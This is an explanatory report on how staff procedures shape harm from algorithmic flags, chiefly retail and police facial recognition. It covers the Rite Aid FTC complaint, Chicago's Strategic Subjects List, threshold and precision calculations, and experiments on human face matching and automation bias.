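# How staff procedures shape what happens to people flagged by algorithms

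## What a flag is and how it can lead to harm

Many organisations use software to pick out people who may pose a risk. Supermarkets use it to spot suspected shoplifters, police forces to find wanted people in a crowd, banks to catch fraud, and online services to find users who threaten violence. The software produces a flag, which marks a person, account or event as a possible risk. A flag sent to staff in real time is an alert.

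Staff usually decide what happens after a flag. They may ignore it, check it, stop the person, freeze the account or call the police. An escalation protocol is the set of written rules for who checks a flag, what they may do, and when and to whom they pass it on. A careful protocol can let staff drop a wrong flag before the person concerned hears of it. Even when a flag is correct, staff working under a careless protocol can accuse the wrong person, as managers in British supermarkets have done.

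### Kinds of flag

An identity match links a person to a stored record. In live facial recognition, a camera films passers-by while software compares their faces with a watchlist, the stored set of people the system looks for. Facewatch, which supplies this technology to UK shops, keeps a watchlist of people whom shops have reported for theft or violence, and alerts staff when someone walking in appears to match a person on it.

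Other software looks for an object or a kind of behaviour, such as a person walking against the flow of a crowd. This movement is easy to detect, but as SecuritySA's *The consequences of false alerts* points out, it need not mean that anything is wrong. A risk score is a number that estimates how likely something is, such as a person on probation offending again. A bank's software may put a fraud flag on an account when a customer suddenly sends a large sum to a stranger. A chat service may flag a conversation in which a user describes a plan to hurt someone.

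Some of these flags are easier to check than others. A shop worker can compare two faces in a few seconds, but nobody can tell whether a risk score is right by looking at a person. Even a correct identity match only establishes who someone is, so it doesn't show whether a person with a past theft on record has come in to steal again.

### From flag to correction

The process can have six steps: the flag itself, verification, decision, approach, referral and correction. Staff drop many flags early, and some systems skip a step. For example, a bank's software may block a payment before any human has seen it.

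Harm can begin as soon as the software raises the flag. Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* reports that security staff monitored some shoppers after Facewatch alerts. Being followed around a shop is embarrassing even if nobody says anything.

Verification is a human check of the flag before anyone acts on it. The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, a public account of a five-month trial in 2026, describes officers weighing how alike the two images were, the software's similarity score and the conditions at the scene. Facewatch's privacy notice, *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*, explains that the shop worker who receives an alert compares it with the customer and can press "no match" to delete it. *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, ties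 the level of human involvement to the risk of harm, so stopping someone in a public space calls for more of it than opening a door to an authorised visitor.

Staff then decide how to respond. Facewatch leaves this decision to each shop, whose response can range from doing nothing to intervening. An override is a decision not to follow the system's recommendation. The typical harms at this stage are exclusion and lost money. For example, a shop can bar someone from its branches, and a bank can freeze an account that someone needs to pay their rent.

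A wrong flag becomes a public event at the approach, when staff or officers confront the person. *Victims of facial recognition misidentification* (2024), by the British privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, describes a 19-year-old who was searched, called a thief and thrown out by Home Bargains staff, then barred from other shops using Facewatch. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recounts how the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, and one bad match led to the search of an 11-year-old girl. The person can also be injured if anyone uses force.

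Referral means passing the person's details to the police or another authority, and it brings the risk of arrest. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) describes how police handcuffed Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, and held him in a cell for 10 hours over a burglary in Milton Keynes, where he had never been. Porcha Woodruff, an American who was eight months pregnant, spent 11 hours in detention over a carjacking, although footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by March 2026.

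Correction should undo all this. Staff withdraw the flag, delete the record behind it and issue a stand-down, an instruction that cancels the flag and must reach everyone who received it. Without a stand-down, the person can face the same accusation in the next shop. The distress can also continue after the error is corrected. The BBC's *Facial recognition error sees woman accused of theft* reports that Danielle Horan, whom Home Bargains stores had wrongly reported to Facewatch, said she felt anxious and sick for a week. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* reports that a man who had to leave a Home Bargains store said he was scared to go into a shop.

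Staff can also do harm by ignoring a correct flag. Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, told Scottish Grocer (2026) that an alert is a chance for shop workers to prevent a theft or a violent incident, rather than a record of a past crime. Fisher is selling the product, but his point applies to any flag. A bank that approves a flagged payment may cost a customer their savings, and a moderator who dismisses a real threat may leave its target in danger. These failures are harder to see than a wrongful ejection. When shop staff ignore an alert, nobody is stopped and so nobody complains about it, and the alert disappears from the staff's view within an hour under the rules in Facewatch's privacy notice.

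### False positives and handling errors

A false positive is a flag that is wrong about the person, such as a "known thief" flag on someone who has stolen nothing. A handling error is a mistake staff make after a flag, such as approaching the wrong person, and it can happen whether or not the flag is correct.

Some incidents are clearly false positives, and others are clearly handling errors. IBTimes UK's *UK Woman Mistaken As Shoplifter By Facewatch* reports that Facewatch acknowledged a misidentification in the case of the 19-year-old, which makes it a false positive. Sainsbury's staff made a handling error when they ejected Warren Rajah from a London store in early 2026. He was not on the watchlist, and someone else in the shop had triggered the alert, according to the trade magazine Forecourt Trader.

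Staff at a B&M store in Cardiff accused Byron Long of having stolen £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit, but the store's own footage later showed that he had paid. Both B&M and Facewatch called this human error, and Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition* contrasted it with a false positive by the software. That is fair in a narrow sense, because the watchlist entry seems to have been wrong and the software may well have recognised the right face. But the flag wrongly marked Long as a thief, so for him it was a false positive, whoever caused it. Facewatch gave Horan a similar explanation, telling her that it "relies on information submitted by stores".

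People can call the same incident both "human error" and "system error", because some use "system" to mean only the matching software, while others include everything between the camera and the customer, such as the watchlist and the store's managers. The argument came up again in August 2026, when managers at a Sainsbury's in East Dulwich told a shopper named Matt Arnold to leave. According to Asian Trader's *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*, Facewatch said that it had sent a correct alert and that the store had mishandled it, and Sainsbury's agreed. But *Sainsbury's Suspends Facial Recognition AI After Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation*, an entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental body, classed the case as an AI incident "even if human error contributed", on the ground that the harm would not have occurred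 without the software's output. An AI wrote that entry and it is not the OECD's official view, but the reasoning is sound.

The facts are also in some doubt. IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Failure* reports that Arnold said he saw his own face circled in red on a monitor as he left. That is hard to reconcile with an alert about somebody else, unless the screen circles faces for some other reason.

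How a company labels a mistake affects how it tries to fix it. If it finds human error, it retrains the staff of one store. But if the same mistake happens at a second store in the chain, as it did at Sainsbury's, the procedure seems a more likely cause than the individual manager.

### Threshold, precision and base rate

Facial recognition software turns each face into a set of measurements and calculates a score for how similar two sets are. The threshold is the score above which the system raises a flag. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the official vocabulary for police use of live facial recognition in England and Wales, describes it as a setting that the user can change. Some UK police systems use 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to POST, the office that briefs the UK Parliament on science. The score measures how alike two faces are, so 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance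 that they belong to the same person. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives, but the system misses more true matches. Staff protocols also contain thresholds, which are standards a case must meet before staff take a given step. A shop might let workers watch anyone who triggers an alert but require a manager's confirmation before they ask anyone to leave.

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the sought people are among everyone scanned. If b is the base rate, t the share of sought people whom the system catches and f the share of everybody else whom it wrongly flags, then:

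precision = (b × t) ÷ (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

The share of a system's flags that are correct, called its precision, depends on how many of the people it scans are on the watchlist, even when the software stays the same. Suppose a hypothetical system scans a million shoppers, flags 90% of those on its watchlist and wrongly flags 0.02% of the rest. If one shopper in 1,000 is on the watchlist, the system raises 900 correct flags and about 200 wrong ones, a precision of 82%. If one in 10,000 is, it raises 90 correct flags and still about 200 wrong ones, so precision falls to 31%. If one in 100,000 is, 9 of about 209 flags are correct, or 4%.

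A low base rate also makes accuracy easy to inflate. *Facial recognition* (Dix, 2026) estimates that people in the UK make about 20 billion shopping visits a year and shoplift on roughly one in 10,000 of them. A system that never flagged anybody would therefore be right 99.99% of the time.

The two ways of counting can give very different error rates. In Western Australia, 9 of 292 alerts were wrong, or about 3%, but the police force reports the rate as 0.00065%, which is the share of all faces scanned. The table compares this with the Metropolitan Police's results, a set of Essex deployments from Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*, and a trial at London railway stations from Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The last row is an older deployment at Oxford Circus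 that Big Brother Watch uses to criticise counting by faces.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong, as share of faces | Wrong, as share of alerts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | 3 to 4 million (inferred from the rate) | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% | POST |
| Essex, 2023–25 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.0003% | 1.6% | Biometric Update |
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% | Western Australian Police Force |
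| London stations, 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% | Big Brother Watch |
| Oxford Circus, February 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | 0.081% | 87.5% | Big Brother Watch |

The Metropolitan Police, Essex and the railway stations have almost the same error rate per face scanned, yet the share of alerts that are wrong ranges from 0.5% to 100%. The station trial produced only one alert, which is far too few to judge it by, but a high share of wrong alerts is expected where hardly anyone on the watchlist walks past. For a person whom an officer is about to stop, that share matters more than the error rate per face.

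None of these figures covers missed alerts, in which the system fails to flag a person on the watchlist who walks past. The College of Policing explains that forces measure these by putting their own staff on a test watchlist and sending them through the crowd.

### What the 99.98% figure means

Facewatch claims 99.98% accuracy, and Sainsbury's repeats the figure when it apologises to customers. Facewatch sends more than 50,000 alerts a month. If 0.02% of alerts are wrong, about 10 people a month are wrongly flagged. *UK retailers get 297,433 alerts on repeat offenders* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the company's count for the first half of 2026, and at the same error rate about 59 of those alerts would be wrong. But if 0.02% of all faces scanned are wrongly matched, every 10 million scans (an invented figure) would produce 2,000 false positives. Arnold understood the figure this way and objected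 that even a small error rate affects many people when millions visit Sainsbury's each week.

The company's wording suggests that its accuracy figure refers to alerts. In an announcement published by Asian Trader as *Facewatch to launch UK-first real-time police alert capability*, Facewatch attributes "99.98% operational accuracy" to a process in which two algorithms check each match and a human then verifies it before an alert is sent. *Facewatch launches crime platform with police alerts* (Salivio, 2026) reports the claim in the same terms. Facewatch's website credited an earlier figure of 99.97% to "the combination of humans and AI". A rate for the whole process only makes sense if it describes the alerts the process produces. Fisher also defended the company by comparing three mistaken challenges with more than 500,000 alerts a year.

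That is the most likely reading, but Facewatch's announcement doesn't give a denominator or explain who decides that an alert was wrong. The company's privacy notice is also unclear about whether a person checks every alert. According to one passage, an alert goes out if the similarity is at least 99% *or* an analyst sees a match, but according to another, a trained employee checks every alert.

Even if the figure refers to alerts, it covers less than it seems to. Analysts can tell from two pictures whether they show the same person, but not whether the shop's original accusation was true, so a case like Long's could count as a success. IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter* observed that the figure covers only the steps up to the alert reaching a shop worker's device. It therefore leaves out every error in handling the alert, such as those in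 Fisher's three cases. In addition to any handling errors, 500,000 alerts would include about 100 wrong matches at the company's own rate.

A number like 99.98% may also make the staff who hear it more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output despite contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence. Researchers have studied this bias in experiments. A manager who believes the system is almost never wrong has little reason to look closely at the customer's face, even though the 99.98% does not cover that final comparison.

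## Deciding which flags reach staff and what each one says

Before any worker sees a flag, managers and suppliers decide who goes on the watchlist, how good each photograph must be and where to set the threshold. They also decide who receives an alert, and whether it shows a similarity score, the reason for the listing and what staff may do. US regulators have described in detail how these choices went wrong at Rite Aid, the pharmacy chain whose staff searched an 11-year-old girl.

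### The Rite Aid complaint

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, sued Rite Aid in December 2023. No court has tested the allegations in its complaint, which is an exhibit to the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and said it "fundamentally" disagreed with those about facial recognition.

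According to the FTC, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from about October 2012 to July 2020 without telling customers. Most of the stores were in and around big cities such as New York, Los Angeles and Philadelphia. The watchlist held people whom Rite Aid believed had committed or attempted crimes in its stores, along with some whom the police were looking for. The company trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and they added at least tens of thousands of people. Rite Aid generally kept the photographs indefinitely. With the same software, a longer watchlist tends to produce more false positives because each shopper is compared with more faces.

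Many of the photographs were poor. Rite Aid's written standards called for even lighting, both ears in view, no glasses and a neutral expression, but staff often used blurry stills from security cameras, phone photos or even photographs of a video screen. One employee told the supplier that most of the images from the recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many incidents happened at night, when the cameras performed worst. An executive complained that one entry with a bad photograph, uploaded earlier the same day, had already caused "dozens of false alerts". The entry carried an instruction to contact the police.

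When a customer's face scored above the threshold, the system sent an alert to employees' work phones. It usually showed both pictures and an instruction, but no score. Rite Aid used four main instructions:

- "Approach and Identify", which covered most entries, meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.
- "Observe and Provide Customer Service" called for watching the person.
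- "Pharmacy Patient – Escort to Pharmacy" applied to people who had come for medicine.
- "911 Alert" meant telling the police that a potentially violent or dangerous person had entered the store.

The instruction depended on why the person was on the list, not on how strong the match was, so a weak match to a "911 Alert" entry carried the same instruction as a strong one.

Staff were supposed to act only if they believed the match was correct, and to call out the listed person's name before asking anyone to leave. But by July 2020 most entries had no name. Employees recorded thousands of times when they had asked customers to leave because of a match to an entry without a name.

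In one five-day period, Rite Aid's system sent over 900 alerts for a single listed person, in more than 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Employees asked some of the flagged customers to leave. Between December 2019 and July 2020, over 5,000 alerts went to stores more than 100 miles from the store that had created the entry. Rite Aid could have prevented many of these by sending alerts only to nearby stores, though it would then have missed thieves who travel. It could also have suspended any entry that triggered alerts in distant cities on the same day, with very little downside.

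Rite Aid's training materials barely mentioned false positives, if at all. Alerts from its second supplier did carry a warning that the match was only "PROBABLE" and that "Discretion is advised". Many employees learned about the errors from experience, and some expressed frustration at false alerts from entries made at faraway stores. Company policy required employees to record an outcome for every alert, and they could choose "Bad Match", but between December 2019 and July 2020 they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts. An entry from a store in the Bronx triggered over 1,000 alerts between mid-May and July 2020, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and the entry stayed active even though every outcome they recorded was "Bad Match".

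Employees also went beyond the instructions in the alerts. When the instruction was to observe the customer or provide service, they recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them. Mild instructions do little to protect flagged customers if nobody checks whether staff follow them.

The 11-year-old's mother told Rite Aid that she had missed work because her daughter was so distraught after the search. In another store, employees called the police on a Black woman and asked her to leave because of an alert. They then realised that the alert was wrong. They described the watchlist photograph as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". Anyone who compared the two pictures would have noticed the mismatch, so the staff probably acted on the instruction without looking properly.

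The FTC alleged that the system was especially likely to harm Black, Asian and Latino customers, and women. Part of the reason was where Rite Aid installed it. About 80% of all its stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where another group was the largest. The software also seems to have worked less well for some groups. Low-scoring alerts were more likely to be wrong, and alerts were significantly more likely to have low scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, or when they were for entries with typically female names. The evidence about accuracy is indirect, because Rite Aid never measured its false positives by race or sex.

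### Rules for the watchlist

The settlement bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. If the company uses any other system to identify or track customers by their physical traits, it must notify the people affected and give them a way to complain. It must also have a reasonable basis for adding each person to a watchlist and enforce written quality standards for the images. At least once a month, it must review the list and remove entries that have produced two or more wrong results.

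These are good rules. Under them, the Bronx entry would probably have been removed within about a month, provided that staff recorded the bad matches. But a monthly review is too slow for an entry that produces 900 alerts in five days.

The requirement for a reasonable basis guards against listing innocent people, which can happen even when the photograph is good. B&M, for example, could have avoided accusing Byron Long by checking its own footage before listing him. Image quality matters for police lists too. PoliticsHome reports that Essex Police blamed its one false match on a poor watchlist photograph.

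### What to show on the alert

Rite Aid's staff had no way to tell a weak match from a strong one. Showing them the score could have helped, but a score can also change how a face looks to the person checking it.

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 American adults to compare a photograph of a criminal with three lookalikes. In one task, each lookalike came with a randomly assigned score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants rated how similar each face was to the criminal's, from 1 to 7. Faces scored 98 got an average rating of 4.21, while those scored 84 got 3.20. Yet the scores made no difference to whom participants picked as the criminal. Among those who picked someone, 34.5% chose the face with the highest score and 33.6% the face with the lowest.

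In the other task, the researchers replaced the scores with random background details. One lookalike had supposedly committed similar crimes, another had been in prison at the time of the offence, and the third had served in the US Coast Guard. Participants most often misidentified the one who had supposedly committed similar crimes. On a shop's watchlist, the reason for a listing is usually an accusation of theft, so this result suggests that the reason could mislead staff more than the score does.

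The participants were not trained examiners, and choosing among three faces differs from judging a single alert. The researchers had also planned to exclude people who failed an attention check, but only 14% passed, so they kept everyone in. If participants overlooked many of the details, the experiment may understate the influence of those details.

A colleague's opinion can have a similar effect. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, participants were first told what a fictional "super-recogniser", someone exceptionally good at recognising faces, had decided. Their own decisions shifted towards that answer, and participants who were good with faces were no less susceptible. A shop worker who has heard that someone at Facewatch already verified the match may likewise treat their own check as a formality.

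One solution is to show information in stages. The alert would first show only the two photographs, and the worker would judge whether they show the same person. If the worker says yes, the alert would show the reason for the listing and the permitted action. Staff need the reason at that point, particularly if the person may be violent. The score could stay hidden and be used by the software to determine whether to send an alert and which actions to allow. Neither experiment tested this arrangement in a shop, but it would be easy to try.

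### A list without instructions

Rite Aid attached an instruction to each entry. The Chicago Police Department took almost the opposite approach with its Strategic Subjects List, which named people at high risk of involvement in gun violence. The department sent the first version to district commanders in March 2013. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated that version for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation.

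For each person, the model behind the list used arrest records to count how many people arrested with them had later become homicide victims, and how many victims there were among people arrested with those associates. It gave more weight to recent links. The resulting score estimated a person's risk of being killed, not how dangerous they were to others. Staff then adjusted the selection using police intelligence, which produced a list of 426 people.

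The department told commanders to tailor their response to each person and pointed them to its existing gang programmes, but gave no specific guidance. The researchers interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and observed 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders were supposed to account for their work on the list. More than two-thirds of the presentations did not mention the list. In seven districts, officers sought people out at home or elsewhere. In ten, they made contact if they happened to notice someone on the list, and the other five did both. Only one district had a formal programme, in which the commander or a deputy went with a non-profit worker to warn people that they were at risk of being killed.

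To measure the effect, the researchers needed similar people who were not on the list. The department had refused to choose people for the list at random, but it had left off some people with high scores, partly because their districts had too many high scorers. The researchers started with 17,754 people who had at least one arrest link to a homicide victim. They gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, arrest history, police contact and risk score, and adjusted statistically for the remaining differences.

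Over the next year, people on the list were neither more nor less likely to be shot or killed than the comparison group. They were about 50% more likely to have a recorded police contact and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though the arrest estimate is shaky because only nine people on the list were arrested for shootings. The list was meant to identify likely victims, but police explained the higher arrest rate by telling the researchers that officers looked through it for possible suspects after a shooting.

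Saunders and her colleagues thought this might have helped the police catch more of the people responsible. *Patrolling the Future* (2020), a later undergraduate thesis, gives some reason for doubt. It found that people eligible for the list were 2.07 times more likely to be found not guilty of all charges than similar people who were not eligible. This would be expected if police were arresting eligible people on weaker evidence, though people with earlier drug arrests accounted for the result.

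It is hard to know how much better the list would have worked with proper instructions. Hollywood blamed the failure more on implementation than on the idea of predicting crime (Fortune, 2016), but the published evaluation leaves open the possibility that this kind of programme cannot work. Only three of Chicago's 405 homicide victims in the following year were on the list, so even a perfect response would have prevented fewer than 1% of the killings. Still, the lack of instructions probably contributed to the misuse. The list did not separate people who might commit violence from people who might be victims of it, and officers had little information about which kind of person they were dealing with. According to the police and the model's developers, a later version showed each person's risk factors to help officers choose a response.

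### Matching the threshold to the action

The best threshold depends on what staff will do when an alert arrives. Suppose a shop's system produces 100 correct alerts and 40 false ones in a month, and a higher threshold would cut these to 85 and 10. Precision would rise from 71% to 89%, and 30 people would be spared a false alert, but the shop would lose 15 correct alerts.

The table compares the two settings for three responses, assuming staff respond to every alert the same way. The points for benefit and harm are invented. Each total is the number of correct alerts times the benefit, minus the number of false alerts times the harm.

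| Response | Benefit per correct alert | Harm per false alert | Total at lower threshold | Total at higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the person | 4 | 1 | 360 | 330 |
| Starting a conversation | 10 | 5 | 800 | 800 |
| Calling the police | 20 | 60 | −400 | 1,100 |

If staff only watch people, the lower threshold is better, because a false alert does little harm. If they call the police, the lower threshold does more harm than good, so the shop should choose the higher one. If they talk to the person, the two thresholds are equally good, so the choice depends on how staff handle the conversation. Offering help does much less harm to an innocent customer than accusing them.

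More generally, if B is the benefit of acting on a correct alert and C is the harm of acting on a false one, staff should act only when the chance that the alert is correct is greater than:

C ÷ (B + C)

With the points above, an alert needs a 20% chance of being right to justify watching someone, 33% to justify a conversation and 75% to justify calling the police. Of the 45 alerts that the higher threshold removes, 15 are correct, so each has a 33% chance of being right. That is high enough for watching someone but far too low for calling the police.

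A shop could use both thresholds, letting staff watch anyone who scores above the lower one but allowing a call to the police only for scores above the higher one. A good human check reduces the benefit of the higher threshold. If staff catch half of the false alerts at either setting without rejecting any correct ones, the higher threshold spares 15 people instead of 30. It is then worthwhile only if a false alert does more harm than a correct one does good.

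Saunders and colleagues make the same argument about predictive policing, noting that false positives matter less when the response is harmless and cheap but can become "a huge problem" when it is invasive. They also mention a study that tried to identify problem police officers using a 50% cut-off, which implies that wrongly flagging a good officer and missing a bad one are equally bad. Any threshold implies a similar judgement, even if nobody has written it down.

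The seriousness of the threat can also affect the threshold for a match. Suffolk Police normally uses at least 0.55 for live facial recognition, but PoliticsHome reports that it might use a lower threshold right after a terrorist attack, when missing a suspect could lead to deaths. South Wales Police uses 0.64 and requires "a full rationale" for any reduction, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. These numbers are only comparable between forces that use the same software. Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* found that no law set the threshold, and POST notes that a government consultation on a new legal framework ended in February 2026.

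An organisation can also revise its threshold after seeing the results, as a New Zealand supermarket chain did during a trial. British police chiefs tried this in 2024 with a different kind of facial recognition, which compares images from sources such as security cameras with custody photographs after a crime. A government-commissioned review had found that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias. The council reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads".

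With the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, according to DESIblitz, citing The Guardian. But these figures include both correct and incorrect matches. To judge whether the threshold was too strict, the police chiefs needed to know how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person, and what officers would have done to the people who were wrongly matched.

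## How well staff can check a flag, and what training changes

An alert that shows staff two photographs only helps if they can tell whether both show the same person. Matching strangers' faces is much harder than recognising friends and relatives, which people can do even from bad photographs. That experience leads most people to expect matching to be easy. Psychologists have measured how often people get it wrong, both alone and when shown a computer's answer. Most of these experiments concern faces, so they are a better guide to shop and police alerts than to fraud flags or risk scores.

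### Matching unfamiliar faces

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked passport officers to compare photographs with the people who presented them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. On a standard test with pairs of photographs, they did no better than the general public. This is one of the closest experiments to what a shop worker does, because the officers compared a photograph with a live person.

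Checking a flag can be harder than checking a passport, because software that searches a large database picks out the people who look most like the face on camera, so those it wrongly flags tend to be lookalikes. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well people judge such similar faces. Each participant saw an applicant's passport photograph above eight other faces, which the software had picked from more than a million passport holders. In half of the trials, one of the eight was the applicant, photographed years earlier. Participants had 18 seconds to pick a match or decide that there was none.

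Untrained people got 47.6% of these trials right. Passport officers who checked about 60 such lists a day got 48.1%, and their years of experience made no difference. Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, got 69.1%. They missed as many true matches as everyone else but picked the wrong person less often, which protects innocent people.

The error rates would probably be lower for a typical shop alert, which shows one candidate instead of eight and may use a more recent photograph. The experiment also doesn't show why the examiners were better. They had more training than the other officers, but may have stayed in the role because they were already good at it.

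### How the system's answer changes a judgement

Anchoring is the tendency to lean towards the first answer people receive. Staff are at risk of it as soon as they start checking an alert, because they already know that the software found a match.

In an early test, described in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) put a label such as "same" or "different" next to each pair of faces. People were less accurate when the label was wrong, even if they had been told to ignore the labels.

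Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured the size of the effect. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces, half of which showed the same person. Some volunteers saw no labels, while others saw a label on each pair, supposedly from a computer or another person. Each pair carried the label "same person" for half of the volunteers who saw labels and "different people" for the other half.

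| Label | Matching pairs accepted | Non-matching pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The effect was the same whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a human, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement than said they distrusted computers.

There are two ways a label could cause this. It might distract people from the faces, or it might change how much similarity they need to see before they accept a match. Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate the two. Let H be the share of matching pairs that people accept and F the share of non-matching pairs they accept. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then:

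sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Sensitivity measures how well people distinguish matches from non-matches, and the criterion measures how reluctant they are to accept a match. Sensitivity was 1.24 with the "same" label and 1.38 with the "different" label, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The criterion was 0.05 with the "same" label and 0.27 with the "different" label, a statistically reliable difference. The volunteers could tell faces apart about equally well with either label, but they needed less convincing to accept a match when the label was "same". Telling staff to concentrate harder is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

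An imperfect check can still be useful. Suppose staff accept 72% of correct flags and 25% of false ones, as the volunteers did with the "same" label. If a system raises 90 correct flags and 200 false ones, staff would confirm about 65 correct and 50 false. Precision would rise from 31% to 56%, but more than four in ten of the people they approached would still be innocent.

With 900 correct flags and 200 false ones, precision would rise from 82% to 93%. But staff would reject 252 correct flags along with 150 false ones, which may not be a good trade.

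Professionals are also prone to anchoring. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled the lists of possible matches from fingerprint software. Examiners spent more time on whichever print appeared at the top, and more often declared it a match.

The software seems to influence people more when faces are harder to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people relied on its answer more when the faces were masked. Blurry watchlist photographs, which already cause more false alerts, might have a similar effect and make staff less able to reject those alerts.

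### People and software together

Companies often present human review as a safeguard on top of the software. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) tested whether people using a computer's answers do better than the computer alone.

In five experiments, people in the UK judged 84 pairs of faces by themselves and then another 84, for which some of them also saw a computer's answers. The researchers based these answers on real software, which had made no mistakes on the test, and reversed some to create errors. The researchers asked participants to correct the computer whenever they thought it was wrong. The table shows the share of correct answers in each group that had the computer's help.

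| Computer's answers | People alone | Computer alone | People with the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly accurate | 75.5% | 97.6% | 83.5% |
| Highly accurate, with a similarity score | 76.2% | 97.6% | 86.6% |
| Fairly accurate | 76.6% | 92.9% | 84.0% |
| Fairly accurate, but participants did not know the exact rate | 74.3% | 92.9% | 81.2% |
| Wrong only on pairs that people find easy | 75.3% | 90.5% | 82.9% |
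| Wrong only on pairs that people find hard | 76.5% | 90.5% | 83.1% |
| Barely better than guessing | 73.9% | 54.8% | 73.6% |
| Barely better than guessing, but participants did not know the exact rate | 76.0% | 54.8% | 75.0% |

A good computer made people more accurate, but every group that had one would have done better by accepting all of its answers. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) found the same pattern among 129 Americans, who scored 78.9% with a system that was right 92.3% of the time.

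Automation bias did not cause most of the mistakes. In the first group in the table, the computer was wrong on only 2 of the 84 pairs, but the average participant gave about 14 wrong answers, so at least 12 of those must have come from rejecting a correct answer. The computer that was barely better than guessing did no measurable harm, so people were not following it blindly.

This is only partly reassuring for someone the software has wrongly flagged. Staff who check alerts see only cases where the software has found a match. If they reject a correct alert, a listed person walks past, but if they accept a false one, they may confront an innocent person. Participants accepted many of the computer's errors. In one experiment, the computer made mistakes only on pairs that at least about nine in ten people had judged correctly on their own, yet accuracy on these pairs still fell when participants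 saw the wrong answer. This helps explain how Rite Aid employees could act on an alert whose photograph looked nothing like the customer.

The experiments only weakly support the worry that an impressive accuracy figure, such as Facewatch's 99.98%, will stop staff from checking properly. Carragher and Hancock found no difference between people who knew the computer's exact accuracy and people who knew only that it was right on "most" pairs.

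Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, showed 94 people answers from a single piece of software that was right about 93% of the time. They described it as three different systems, one 95% accurate, one 70% accurate and one of unknown accuracy. Participants' accuracy did not differ reliably between the three.

The closest test of an accuracy figure like Facewatch's is *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024). The researchers told Londoners that the face recognition system had been over 99.9% accurate on similar tests, and it made no mistakes in the experiment. No participant matched its score, so everyone must have overruled it at least once. A high figure may have more influence on employees who hear it repeatedly from their managers,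 but none of these experiments tested this.

The evidence on similarity scores is mixed. Carragher and Hancock found that adding a score made no reliable difference. Kokje and colleagues found that scores raised accuracy by about one percentage point, but did not help when the software was wrong. Mueller and colleagues found that people who saw only "match" or "mismatch" were more willing to accept a match, and more overconfident on difficult pairs, than people who saw the score. This is a reason to be cautious about hiding scores from staff, even though a misleading score can make two faces look more alike.

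### Rare errors, alarm fatigue and time pressure

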